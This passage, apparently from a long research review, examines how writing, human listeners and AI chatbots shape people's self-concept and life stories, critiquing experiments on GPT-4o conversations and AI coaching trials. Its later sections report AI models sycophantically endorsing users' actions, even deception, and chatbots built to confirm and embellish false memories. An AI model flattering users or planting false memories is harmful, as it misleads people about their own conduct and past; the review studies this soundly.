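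Another explanation, borrowed from the treatment of anxiety, is exposure. Someone who returns to a frightening memory several times and finds that nothing terrible happens reacts to it less and less. This would explain why writing is upsetting at first. In Smyth's studies, writing raised distress during the session by 0.84 standard deviations, a larger effect than any later improvement. But the studies with the most distress did not have the largest benefits. Smyth suggests that some distress may be necessary but that more doesn't help.

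Stapleton, Zhang and Berman (2021), in *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, ran an experiment that also bears on exposure, with 120 students who could each name at least two distressing events. Eighty of them wrote about one of these events for two ten-minute periods, and the rest wrote about something interesting. The 80 then felt stronger and less upset about the event they had written about than about the other one, and made less effort to avoid thinking about it. Their fear and their intrusive thoughts did not differ between the two events. Exposure predicts a benefit confined to one memory, although fewer intrusive thoughts about the event would have been stronger evidence for it. The result also suggests that if Mara wrote about the closure of her desk, she might feel differently about the closure but not about another painful event, such as a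 divorce. Changing a whole life story could take many more sessions.

A third account, the closest to narrative identity, is that writing helps people build a coherent story of what happened. Researchers have tested it mainly by counting words. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count checks each word in an essay against a dictionary and calculates, for instance, the percentage of causal words ("because", "effect") and insight words ("realise", "understand"). In Pennebaker's analyses, people whose health or grades improved often used few of these words at first and many by the last day. Smyth et al. point out that this evidence is correlational. People who were recovering anyway may have found it easier to explain what had happened to them.

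In *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014) looked at the same words in a randomised trial. They asked heart attack patients to write for 20 minutes on three days, either about the heart attack or about everyday events in the year before it. Three months later, the patients who had written about the heart attack reported a better quality of life. These gains were associated with increased use of positive emotion words and cognitive processing words, which include the causal and insight words. The researchers had also expected negative emotion words to decrease, as exposure would predict, but they reported only the other two changes as mediators.

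This supports the idea of a coherent account, with some reservations. Patients were randomly assigned to write about their heart attacks, but changes in their vocabulary were not randomly assigned. Only 89 of the original 121 patients completed the follow-up, and more had dropped out of the group writing about their heart attacks. A word count is also a poor measure of a story. Mara might write "they closed the desk because I ran it badly" or "I can see now that they closed it because advertising had collapsed", and the program would count a causal word in each. The second sentence might help her, but the first probably would not.

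Pennebaker and Beall's experiment also provides some evidence against the story account. The students who wrote only facts were told to describe the event as a narrative, and they gained little or nothing. A story does not seem to be enough if the writer leaves out their feelings. Several processes may still work together, and Stapleton and colleagues, summing up the earlier research, conclude that each explanation has evidence for and against it. They see more support for exposure, the release of inhibition and self-regulation (learning to manage one's emotions by practising through writing) than for cognitive processing.

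### Thinking instead of writing

Repeatedly returning to a bad event can also do harm. *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* (Valtonen, 2020) describes an experiment by Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof in which 20 students spent 15 minutes a day for three days thinking about their worst experience, while another 20 spent the same amount of time writing about theirs. Four weeks later, the students who had only thought about the experience were less satisfied with their lives than 36 students who had done neither exercise. The students who had written about it reported higher life satisfaction, better mental health and fewer physical symptoms than those who had only thought about it.

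Valtonen takes this as a sign that writing differs strikingly from thinking. That is plausible, since worrying can go on without ever reaching the end of a sentence. But the comparison he describes is between students who wrote and students whom thinking had apparently made worse, so it doesn't show that writing left students better off than doing nothing. It is also unclear whether an evening with an AI companion would be more like writing or thinking. If Mara types the same complaint about her publisher every night in slightly different words, she is writing, but she may also be ruminating, or dwelling repeatedly on what went wrong.

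Writing about pleasant things avoids the distress that expressive writing causes at first, and it has helped in some experiments. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviews 51 studies of such exercises. In one 2004 study, 90 American students wrote for 20 minutes on three days about either a positive experience or a neutral topic. Those who wrote about a positive experience were in a better mood right afterwards than the control group and made fewer visits to the health centre over the next three months. As in Pennebaker and Beall's experiment, the difference in visits came from a rise in the control group, not a fall in the other group.

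However, the same review describes cheerful exercises that backfired for some people. In a 2008 study of 63 students, one group wrote once a week for three weeks about their best possible self, imagining a future in which everything had gone as well as it could. Compared with similar controls, students in this group later made fewer health centre visits if they did not usually cope by working through their emotions, and more if they did. In a German study of 40 adults, people who rarely thought the worst about pain did so even less after a single session, while people prone to such thoughts had more of them. Both studies were small, and researchers who test enough personality measures will find some that appear to matter by chance. Still, a companion that gave everyone the same uplifting prompt would be relying on an average effect that may not apply to a particular user.

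### Asking for the good that came of it

The exercises so far mostly leave writers to decide what the event meant. In benefit-finding, writers have less choice because they are told to write only about the benefits of a bad experience. This is close to asking for a redemption sequence, except that a benefit-finding essay can leave out the bad beginning. A woman with cancer might write about the friends who visited her without mentioning that she was afraid.

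Hoult and colleagues report that in early studies, benefit-finding produced health gains similar to those of ordinary expressive writing, without the bad mood that expressive writing caused directly afterwards. Among the breast cancer patients in Zhou's review, benefit-finding reduced bodily symptoms by about 9 points on the scale the trials used, and writing about feelings reduced them by about 13. The margins of error overlap, so neither exercise is clearly better. Both effects disappeared after three months, and neither exercise improved mood.

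The evidence for benefit-finding is thinner than it looks in the pooled figures. In the review's list of trials, only two entries have a benefit-finding group and use this symptom scale. Each has 60 women, in groups of 21, 21 and 18. These look like two reports on the same women. If they are, the pooled result comes from 21 women who wrote about benefits and 18 controls, and the meta-analysis counted them twice.

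Another limitation is that these trials measured symptoms, mood, sleep, quality of life and medical appointments, so they can't show whether anyone's self-narrative changed. The essays can't show it either, because researchers had told the women to write about benefits. A woman could write that cancer had brought her closer to her sister, report fewer aches for three months, and still tell her friends that the illness ruined her forties. To find out whether her story had changed, researchers would need to ask her a neutral question about her illness months later and have coders score her answer without knowing which exercise she had done.

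Some writing programmes ask participants to confront a bad event before they look for benefits in it. One that Lee and colleagues describe has a step in between, in which participants reduce the event's importance. Across the Korean studies, structured programmes had about twice the effect of free writing (0.39 against 0.19, before correction for publication bias), which would favour a companion that guides its users. But nine of the 14 structured programmes had four or more sessions, compared with four of the 15 free ones, and programmes with more sessions also tended to have larger effects. The extra sessions might account for some of the difference.

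Rude and colleagues tested a lighter form of guidance with 833 students, who wrote online for 15 minutes on each of three days. One group received the traditional instructions. Another first read a message with a reminder that difficult emotions are universal, a request to treat themselves as they would a friend, and the statement that "even unpleasant emotions often lead to learning and growth". A control group wrote about how they used their time. Two weeks later, the traditional instructions had reduced depression no more than the control task had. The added message helped only the students who wrote long essays.

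Rude and colleagues treat long essays as a sign that the writer was engaged, and advise that motivated people are the most likely to benefit. They may be right, but they did not assign anyone to write at length. The message might have prompted a different sort of student to write long essays in one group than in another. It also combined acceptance, self-kindness and a hint of redemption, so one can't tell which of them produced the effect.

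Jacques and Alves (2025), in *Effects of Reappraisal and Self-Compassion Expressive Writing on Emotion Regulation*, tested two of these kinds of steering separately. They randomly assigned 66 students to instructions that encouraged either reappraisal (seeing an event in a different light) or self-compassion. Heart rate and alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's feelings) fell in both groups. Every student received one of the two sets of instructions, so unsteered writing, or sitting quietly for a while, might have produced the same changes.

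Instructions can also steer how people imagine their future. Hoult and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for gratitude exercises and for writing about one's best possible self. They rated all 51 studies they reviewed as poor or fair in quality, and National Elf Service's *Positive expressive writing for wellbeing* reports that 31 were rated poor. Many of the benefits were also measured very soon after writing. In a 2023 study of 141 Dutch adults, writing about their best possible self for 15 minutes made people more optimistic, but the researchers measured this immediately afterwards. In a study of 42 American medical students, writing three times about their best possible medical career had no overall effect on depression, mood or physical symptoms three months later. Only students who did not usually work through or express their emotions were less depressed than similar students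 in the control group.

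## Laboratory experiments on how a conversation partner changes self-concept

An AI companion replies to every entry, whereas participants in the writing experiments receive no reply, so any change in them must come from the instructions or the writing itself. The best evidence on the effects replies can have comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers control how a conversation partner behaves. Most of these experiments measure self-concept because people can rate their own traits in a few minutes, while a life story can take hours to tell and longer to score.

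### Listening and disagreeing

Inattentive listeners can make a story worse. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) put 126 strangers into pairs and had one person in each pair describe a close call from their own life. Some of the listeners' responses were generic and would have suited almost any story, such as nodding or saying "mhm". Others were specific to what the narrator was saying at that moment, such as wincing at the danger. When the researchers distracted the listeners from the content, the listeners made fewer responses, especially specific ones, and the narrators told their stories less well.

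A listener's inattention can also affect how speakers see themselves. *Inattentive listening undermines self-verification in personal storytelling* (Pasupathi and Rich, 2005) reports two studies with 100 pairs of same-sex friends, in which one friend told the other about a recent experience. Some listeners were attentive and others distracted, and in the first study another group disagreed with the speaker. The studies examined self-verification, which is whether speakers managed to confirm a view they held of themselves, for example that an activity interested them or that an event was typical of them. Distracted friends tended to undermine self-verification, but disagreeable friends did not. Speakers apparently need a response more than agreement, perhaps because a friend who disagrees has at least been listening. However, only the first study included disagreeable friends, so it could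 easily have missed a small effect of disagreement.

Responsive listeners also seem to affect the stories people tell about themselves. *The development of narrative identity in late adolescence and emergent adulthood* (Pasupathi and Hoyt, 2009) reports three studies with 220 adolescents and young adults, who interpreted everyday experiences more when they described them to responsive friends. Of the research on listeners, this comes closest to narrative identity, because people make an event part of their life story by interpreting it. It suggests that a good listener helps people work out what an event means, even without proposing a meaning.

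If these findings carry over to AI, a companion should draw more interpretation out of Mara, the laid-off page designer, than a paper diary would. Saluk et al. (2026) describe good listening as attention, comprehension and positive intention. A chatbot can't make eye contact, but it doesn't get distracted, and it can refer back to a detail in every message she sends, which is roughly what Bavelas's attentive listeners did when they winced. However, the listeners in all of these studies were human, and in Pasupathi's they were friends. Friends already know things about the speaker, and may react differently when a story doesn't fit what they know.

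### Believing what one has told someone

People adapt what they say to their listener, and the adapted version can replace what they remember. Kopietz et al. give the example of a professor talking to a colleague who likes a new graduate student. The professor describes the student's behaviour in her class favourably, and later remembers it as better than she otherwise would have.

E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes demonstrated and named the "saying-is-believing" effect in 1978. Their participants read an essay about a man whose behaviour could be seen kindly or unkindly, for example as persistent or stubborn. They then described him to someone they believed either liked or disliked him. Participants slanted their descriptions to suit this audience, and their own memory of the essay later slanted the same way.

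Knowing what the audience thought wasn't enough to produce the effect. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) point out that it disappeared in the 1978 experiment when participants expected to send a message but never produced it. They explain the effect as a result of shared reality, the feeling that one sees a matter the same way as somebody else. On this account, people adopt their tailored description because telling it to the audience makes it seem like a view they both hold. In the 2005 experiments, message and memory matched more closely among communicators who trusted their audience's judgement of other people.

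These participants were describing a man they had read about in an essay, and people know much more about themselves. In *Self-Concept Change and Self-Presentation* (1992), Dianne Tice tested whether the effect extends to people's views of themselves. She had students present themselves as having a particular trait, such as extraversion or introversion, either publicly, where another person could identify them, or anonymously. When the students later rated themselves, the ratings of those in the public group had shifted more towards the trait, although both groups had behaved in the same way.

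Tice's work supports a mechanism called reflected appraisal, in which people see themselves partly as they think others see them. Wallace and Tice later reviewed it in *Reflected Appraisal Through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*. A student who has just acted extraverted in front of someone can imagine that this person now considers them extraverted, but a student who did the same thing anonymously has no observer whose opinion they can imagine.

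It isn't clear whether a chatbot counts as an audience. Suppose that after a bad day, Mara describes herself as someone who always lands on her feet. Writing this in a locked notebook would resemble Tice's anonymous condition, while telling her sister would be a public claim that her sister might remember. Telling a chatbot may have little effect on Mara if she thinks of it as a tool, but the effect could be larger if she expects it to remember what she wrote and hold her to it. Researchers could test this by repeating Tice's experiment with a chatbot as the audience.

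### When partners start to describe themselves alike

In these experiments, one person speaks and the other mostly listens, whereas in an ordinary conversation both people talk and both may change. Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024), in *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, had people rate their own traits and then talk one-on-one with each of the other three members of their group. Afterwards, partners' self-ratings were more alike than before. The more two partners converged, the more they enjoyed their conversation and wanted to talk again, but only when both had changed their self-ratings.

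One proposed mechanism involves predicting the other person's reactions. People tend to start such predictions from what they know about themselves, and some of what they learn about the other person may then carry over into their view of themselves. For example, while talking to a very organised colleague, Mara might imagine how he would plan her week and end up feeling slightly more organised herself.

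Keise Izuma and K. Kakinuma offered a more mundane explanation in 2025. They showed that ratings of all kinds converge when people give them twice. Suppose that two people would each, on reflection, rate their cheerfulness at 60 out of 100. The first time, they use the slider carelessly and put 70 and 50. The second time, they put 63 and 58. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 5, although neither has influenced the other.

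Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025) accepted in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* that people's self-ratings can become more alike without a conversation. They recruited 64 new people, who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, with no conversation in between, and their ratings also became significantly more alike. However, the ratings of people who had talked converged more. The difference between the groups was 0.54 standard deviations when the researchers counted all the conversations, and 0.28 when they counted only the first.

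This supports a smaller version of the finding but leaves two doubts. First, the researchers recruited the comparison group after the original study, so people were not randomly assigned to talk or not. Second, after a single conversation, people had also moved closer to the "normative self-view", roughly the way people typically describe themselves, while the comparison group had not moved significantly closer to it. Someone who moves towards the average gets closer to most other people, including a partner they have not copied at all.

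### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) applied much the same design to a chatbot in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. They recruited 110 American adults online, of whom 92 finished the study. The participants rated themselves on 20 traits, 12 desirable (such as cheerful, organised and loyal) and eight undesirable (such as cranky, jealous and stingy). They then chatted by text with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and rated themselves again.

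The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to personal topics and half to impersonal ones, with 15 topics on each list. The personal topics included the participant's most treasured memory, and the impersonal ones included why cats are so popular on the internet. The chats had to last between five and fifteen minutes, and averaged nine minutes and about 21 turns.

To find out which traits GPT-4o displayed, Li and colleagues had it fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. Participants' average ratings of the chatbot closely matched its ratings of itself (r = 0.95). This correlation is weaker support for the method than it seems, because the list of traits mixes virtues and vices. Anyone who found the chatbot pleasant would rate it high on the virtues and low on the vices, much as it rated itself.

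The outcome was the distance between a participant's self-ratings and GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues scored each trait from 0 to 1, took the difference between the person and the model on each trait, ignored its sign, and added up all 20 differences:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here s is the person's rating and a is the model's. Mathematicians call this the Manhattan distance, after the way one walks between two points on a street grid. A score of 0 would mean that Mara described herself exactly as GPT-4o described itself, and 20 would mean that they were at opposite ends of every scale. With only three traits, and invented ratings for Mara, the calculation looks like this:

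| Trait | GPT-4o | Mara before | Gap before | Mara after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Organised | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Cranky | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Distance | | | 0.68 | | 0.48 |

Li and colleagues call the difference between the two totals the degree of alignment. Here it is 0.20, which is positive because Mara ended up describing herself more as GPT-4o did.

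Across all 92 participants, the average alignment was 0.25 (d = 0.51). The average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83 in the group with personal topics and from 4.55 to 4.38 in the group with impersonal topics, where the change was not significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026). People who chatted for more turns also shifted more, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.25) and participants chose how long to continue.

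Participants who discussed personal topics also became more like one another. The average distance between any two of them fell from 5.32 to 5.07. Only about a dozen of the 1,919 turns mentioned any of the traits directly. When the researchers asked participants at the end whether their view of themselves had changed, 33 of the 46 who had discussed personal topics (72 per cent) said they had noticed no change.

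Li and colleagues conclude that most participants were unaware that their self-concept had changed. They may have been, but the changes were also very small. A fall of 0.36 across 20 traits averages 1.8 points per trait on a slider from 0 to 100, and someone who moved a slider by two points and reported no change in how they saw themselves was arguably right. The d of 0.51 makes the shift look larger because it divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Relative to the initial variation in people's distances from GPT-4o, the fall on personal topics was only 0.22 standard deviations.

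### Did people move towards GPT-4o, or just upwards?

Izuma and Kakinuma's objection applies here too, because everyone filled in the same scale twice within about 15 minutes. Li and colleagues argue that their impersonal group rules it out, since repetition alone should have produced a shift there as well. But the distance in that group fell by 0.16. If repetition and a friendly chat account for that much on their own, about 0.20 remains for the personal topics, or one point per trait. The significant difference between the groups is evidence that something beyond repetition had an effect, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's personality was the cause. People who have just spent nine minutes discussing themselves may use the sliders more carefully than people who have been discussing cats.

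The topics may also have affected the results. The personal list asked people what they were most grateful for, which accomplishment made them proud and what the best gift they ever received was. The experiments on positive writing found that writing about subjects like these can improve people's mood even when nobody replies, so the participants might have thought better of themselves after answering the same questions in a notebook. The experiment had no group that wrote alone, so it can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the replies.

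A pleasant conversation could also make people rate themselves more favourably in general. GPT-4o described itself very favourably, scoring between 0.09 and 0.17 on all eight undesirable traits, while participants' first ratings on those traits averaged between 0.23 and 0.39. Anyone who felt a little better about themselves would therefore rate themselves closer to GPT-4o's scores, even if they had taken on nothing from it.

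The averages for each trait fit this explanation well. All eight undesirable traits fell, with the largest drops, about six points each, in hot-tempered, cranky and stingy. Together, the undesirable traits changed more than twice as much as the desirable ones. The most informative traits are the four on which participants had started out clearly above GPT-4o, because there flattery and alignment predict opposite changes. Participants came to see themselves as very slightly more generous and organised, as flattery predicts, and as slightly less affectionate and loyal, as alignment predicts. All four changes were two points or less and well within the margin of error, so the averages don't show which explanation is right. Individual participants could also have changed in opposite directions without this showing in the averages.

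An experiment could distinguish alignment from flattery by changing the chatbot's personality. If Li and colleagues had also tested a disorganised and irritable version of GPT-4o, alignment would be expected to make people see themselves as more disorganised and irritable, but flattery would not. The researchers kept the default personality because most people use chatbots that way, and they acknowledge that their conclusion may not extend to other personalities.

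The evidence that users became more alike is weaker still. The 46 participants form 1,035 pairs, and Li and colleagues analysed each pair as an independent observation, even though each participant appears in 45 of them. If one unusually gloomy person becomes more cheerful, 45 distances can shrink at once. The analysis therefore understates the uncertainty, and the reported p-value below 0.001 is unreliable. The researchers also did not report this comparison for the impersonal group, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from answering the questionnaire twice.

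The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4o influences people more than another person would, because it had no group with a human partner, and the d of 0.28 from Welker's comparison measures a different quantity. Human partners also vary. Mara's sister, a former colleague and a neighbour may shift her self-concept in different directions, whereas millions of users may talk to the same model. Li and colleagues worry that this could make people's self-concepts more uniform across a society. That is possible if the shifts last and accumulate, but the experiment measured them within minutes, and the researchers describe them as short-term.

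Even a lasting shift of this kind would not be a new self-narrative, because Mara could rate herself two points less cranky and still tell the contamination story about her promotion.

### Adding events that never happened

A self-narrative also depends on what a person remembers, which a conversation partner can change. Elizabeth Loftus showed in the 1970s that the wording of a question can alter what witnesses remember of a car crash. She later worked with Samantha Chan and colleagues on *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), which tested a chatbot as the questioner.

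In that experiment, 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered questions in a survey, while others answered them in a conversation with either a scripted chatbot or one that ran on GPT-4. A control group skipped this step. Five of the questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had arrived by car, although they had come on foot. When people gave a wrong answer, the GPT-4 chatbot confirmed it and added to it, as the researchers had instructed. People who talked to this chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. A week later they still had about as many, and they were more confident in them than the control group was in its own false memories.

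Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues followed this up in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025). In the study, 180 people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots included false details. Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading chatbots increased them more. Since the summaries also gave people false information in writing, the exchange itself seems to have added to the effect.

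The researchers designed these chatbots to mislead, and the participants had no personal stake in the robbery or the article. Mara lived through her year, so she has much more to check a suggestion against. But a companion has no access to what happened to her, and it could mislead her without anyone intending it. It might ask, "How did it feel when they told you in front of everyone?" when her publisher had told her alone in an office. She would probably notice the mistake if it asked that week. Two years later, if the chatbot had meanwhile written several sympathetic paragraphs about her public humiliation, she might be less sure. Neither experiment tested memories like this, so how often it would happen is unknown.

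### Being told that one is right

Sycophancy affects how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

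In both experiments, people who received sycophantic replies were more convinced they had been in the right than people who received less agreeable ones, and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

A further analysis suggests that this may be because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. Suppose Mara is no longer speaking to her former deputy, who believes she knew about the closure in advance. A sycophantic companion might tell her that he has no right to treat her this way. Another companion might ask what he saw in the weeks before April. That question gives her a reason to ring him and a way to see him in her story as more than the person who turned on her.

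The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't vary how often replies mentioned the other person while holding agreement constant. The main result comes from comparing two kinds of reply, so some of the gap could have arisen because the less agreeable model made people doubt themselves rather than because the sycophantic one made them surer. What people said they would do about a conflict may also differ from what they later did. Still, the participants were ordinary adults, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. Their results therefore bear on ordinary users more directly than reports of chatbots sustaining delusions do.

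These results are compatible with Pasupathi and Rich's finding that agreement mattered less than attention, because the effects were different. Their attentive friends helped speakers hold on to a view of themselves, while Cheng's sycophantic model left people surer that they had behaved well. Itzchakov, DeMarree and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *The Listener Sets the Tone*. Talking to an attentive and non-judgemental listener made speakers' attitudes clearer to them, but did not make them more certain that those attitudes were correct. A companion could in principle do the same for Mara, who might finish a conversation knowing that she is angry with her deputy, and why, without being any surer that she is right to be.

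Users may not prefer such a companion. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 participants consistently preferred AI assistants that shared their opinions, and considered them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Sharing a user's personality had little or no such effect, and introverts rated introverted assistants as less trustworthy and competent. The personality result makes it less likely that people in Li's study enjoyed their chats because they had become more like GPT-4o. The preference for shared opinions fits Cheng's finding that people trusted the sycophantic model more. If a company chose between two versions of a companion by asking users which conversation they liked better, it would probably choose the one that agreed with them.

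## Randomised trials of AI-guided reflection against writing alone

Users' ratings of a conversation don't show whether it did them any good. A randomised trial can, but the answer depends on what the trial compares the companion with. Suppose Mara talks to a companion every evening for a month and ends up happier than people on a waiting list. The replies may have helped her, but she has also spent thirty evenings putting her year into words, which she could have done in a notebook. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that answers the same questions in writing and gets no reply:

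AI − nothing = (writing − nothing) + (AI − writing)

A companion's advantage over a waiting list combines the effect of reflecting with whatever the AI adds. The effect of reflecting is small if it is anything like the average effect of expressive writing, about 0.15 standard deviations. But the companion's total advantage may also be small, and then writing could account for much of it.

### An app against a waiting list

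The trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, compared using the app with being on a waiting list, not with writing alone. In autumn 2024, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait for it (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026). The app asks about the user's mood, starts a chat with an AI character called Sunnie, and then suggests an activity, such as journalling or complimenting someone. It also writes a weekly report on the user's moods.

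By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those without it (d = 0.33). They also gained slightly more in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster. Negative emotion, depression, anxiety and stress did not differ between the groups. For the main outcomes that differed, the p-values for change over time were between 0.02 and 0.05, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested.

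Journalling was one of the suggested activities, so some students may have benefited from writing they could have done on paper. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that feeling supported or expecting to improve could also explain part of the result.

Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, the company that makes the app, and sit on its board. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School advises the company and holds shares in it. The other three authors, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. The team registered the trial in advance. These financial interests don't make the numbers wrong, but a waiting list is an easy comparison for a product to beat, and an independent trial with a writing group would be more useful than a repeat of this one.

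### A coach, a questionnaire and no help

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to set three goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals. A second group first had to spend at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their career, their priorities and the work that energised them. The third group discussed the same subjects for an average of 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model.

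Two weeks later, 323 people who had passed the attention checks rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.02 with no support, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with Leon. In the equation above, that gives

0.43 = 0.32 + 0.11

so about three quarters of Leon's advantage over no support also appeared in the group that only wrote. The coach did significantly better than no support (d = 0.33) but not significantly better than the questionnaire (d = 0.08). The split is only a rough estimate, because the questionnaire's own advantage over no support narrowly missed significance (d = 0.24, p = 0.076).

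Dropout may also have made the questionnaire look better than it was. Of the 84 people who gave up during the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. If the least motivated people left, those who stayed might have made good progress anyway.

The coach did make people feel more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire did (d = 0.43). Schimpf and colleagues had planned to test whether this explained any difference in progress. Talking to Leon rather than filling in the questionnaire raised felt accountability by 0.51 points, and each extra point of accountability was associated with 0.29 points more progress. The indirect effect, the product of these two numbers, was 0.15 and statistically significant. The difference in progress between coach and questionnaire that remained after adjusting for accountability was −0.03.

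Accountability is a plausible reason to prefer a coach to a form, but the calculation is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the researchers could randomly assign people to Leon but not to feeling accountable. Someone who already intends to update a CV may both feel more accountable for it and be more likely to do it.

Leon also seems to have widened the range of goals people set. Although the trial was about careers, 40 per cent of the goals in the coach group had nothing to do with work, compared with 11 per cent in the questionnaire group. Leon had instructions to follow users' own priorities when they resisted the career framing, which a questionnaire can't do. However, the coach group's goals were no more self-concordant than the other groups', meaning that they didn't express people's interests and values any better.

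### Four days with an agent or a form

Serena Soh and colleagues at Stanford ran a longer trial that dealt more directly with identity. Soh describes the wider project as an evaluation of digital help for people aged 18 to 30 who are working out who they want to become, including whether AI agents could provide it on a large scale. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) report the trial's design and results in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, then examine its conversations.

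Participants first completed a survey and four days of short daily questionnaires, which recorded how they felt in an ordinary week. Over the next four days they did one career activity a day. On the first day they chose a career goal that suited their interests, values and skills. They then picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, and turned the strategy into three steps with dates. On the last day they imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. They completed another survey at the end and a follow-up a month later.

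The researchers randomly assigned participants to do these activities either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or in a static form with nearly the same questions in the same order. In the larger of the trial's two studies, participants wrote about 1,430 words each with the agent and about 1,440 with the form, so any difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to how much they wrote.

Soh and colleagues first ran the trial with 165 students. They then rewrote the agent's instructions and ran it again with 277 people from an online panel, of whom 224 finished. Based on the daily surveys, the programme seemed to help in both formats. But both groups did the programme, so comparing them gives an estimate only of what the agent added to writing.

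In the second study, the agent's users ended up slightly less settled than the journallers:

| Outcome in the second study | When | Agent compared with journal (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a choice in depth | End of programme | −0.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | End of programme | −0.07 |
| Making career commitments | End of programme | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | End of programme | −0.05 |
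| Sense of purpose and meaning | End of programme | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | End of programme | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | End of programme | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers | One month later | +0.13 |

The programme also raised people's positive mood from day to day, and it did so less in the agent group.

These differences are small. If β here is standardised in the usual way and the groups were about equal in size, it can be read much like a correlation, and doubling it gives an approximate d. The difference in purpose would then be about 0.16, similar in size to the average benefit of expressive writing, but the agent group did worse. The difference in doubt would be about 0.08, meaning that a randomly chosen agent user would be more doubtful than a randomly chosen journaller about 52 times in 100.

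These differences are also not very secure, as they reached significance only in the second study. Career doubt was an exploratory outcome, which means the researchers had not registered it in advance. With this many scales, one or two differences could easily have arisen by chance, although four measures of exploring and committing would be less likely to fall together by chance.

### Less ownership or more openness

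Soh and colleagues explain the result through self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they experience their actions as their own choice. Someone who writes alone decides what to say and when to stop, while someone who talks to an agent has to answer it and may feel that the plan is partly the agent's.

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment showing that people can feel much less ownership of a plan when an AI system writes it. All 470 participants first wrote about the most significant moments of their past year, using prompts based on McAdams's work on narrative identity. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The others copied out, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections.

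The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure than the ones people wrote themselves, but people felt much less ownership of them (4.19 against 6.22 on a seven-point scale) and less commitment to them (4.53 against 6.05). Among those who returned two weeks later, 47 per cent of people given the model's goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 73 per cent of those who had written their own. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help.

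This supports the ownership explanation less than it first appears to, because Chi's participants could not correct the model, which had to infer what they wanted next from an account of their past. If Mara wrote about her evening class and received the goal of a full-time teaching certificate, she might reject it because it was the wrong goal, regardless of who wrote it. In Soh's trial, people described their plans in their own words. Nepal and colleagues checked for copying and found that only two of 6,491 participant turns shared more than a fifth of their wording with the agent's previous message.

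Soh's agent gave more advice in the first study and wrote a closing summary of each participant's reflections, whereas in the second it asked participants to summarise the main themes themselves. If ownership were the whole explanation, one might expect more harm in the first study, but only the second found significant differences. The first study was smaller and its participants were younger, so this comparison can't rule the explanation out.

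The result could also be good news. Most participants were in their early or mid-twenties, and someone who is less attached to a career plan after four days may have noticed something wrong with it. The greater flexibility fits this reading, and so does Schimpf's finding that people who talked to a coach set goals beyond their careers. McAdams and McLean's work on hardship also suggests that exploring at length before settling can help people grow. Nepal and colleagues report only one difference from the one-month follow-up, and it is the largest in the table: agent users were exploring a wider range of careers.

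But open-mindedness doesn't explain why the agent's users explored their choices in less depth or felt less purpose. The conversation seems to have left them slightly worse off, at least at the end of the programme. Whether it was still worthwhile depends on what people did next, and a month is too short to find out. A journaller who had committed firmly to accounting would score well at the end of the programme even if she hated accounting by the following summer.

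### Coding 17,930 turns

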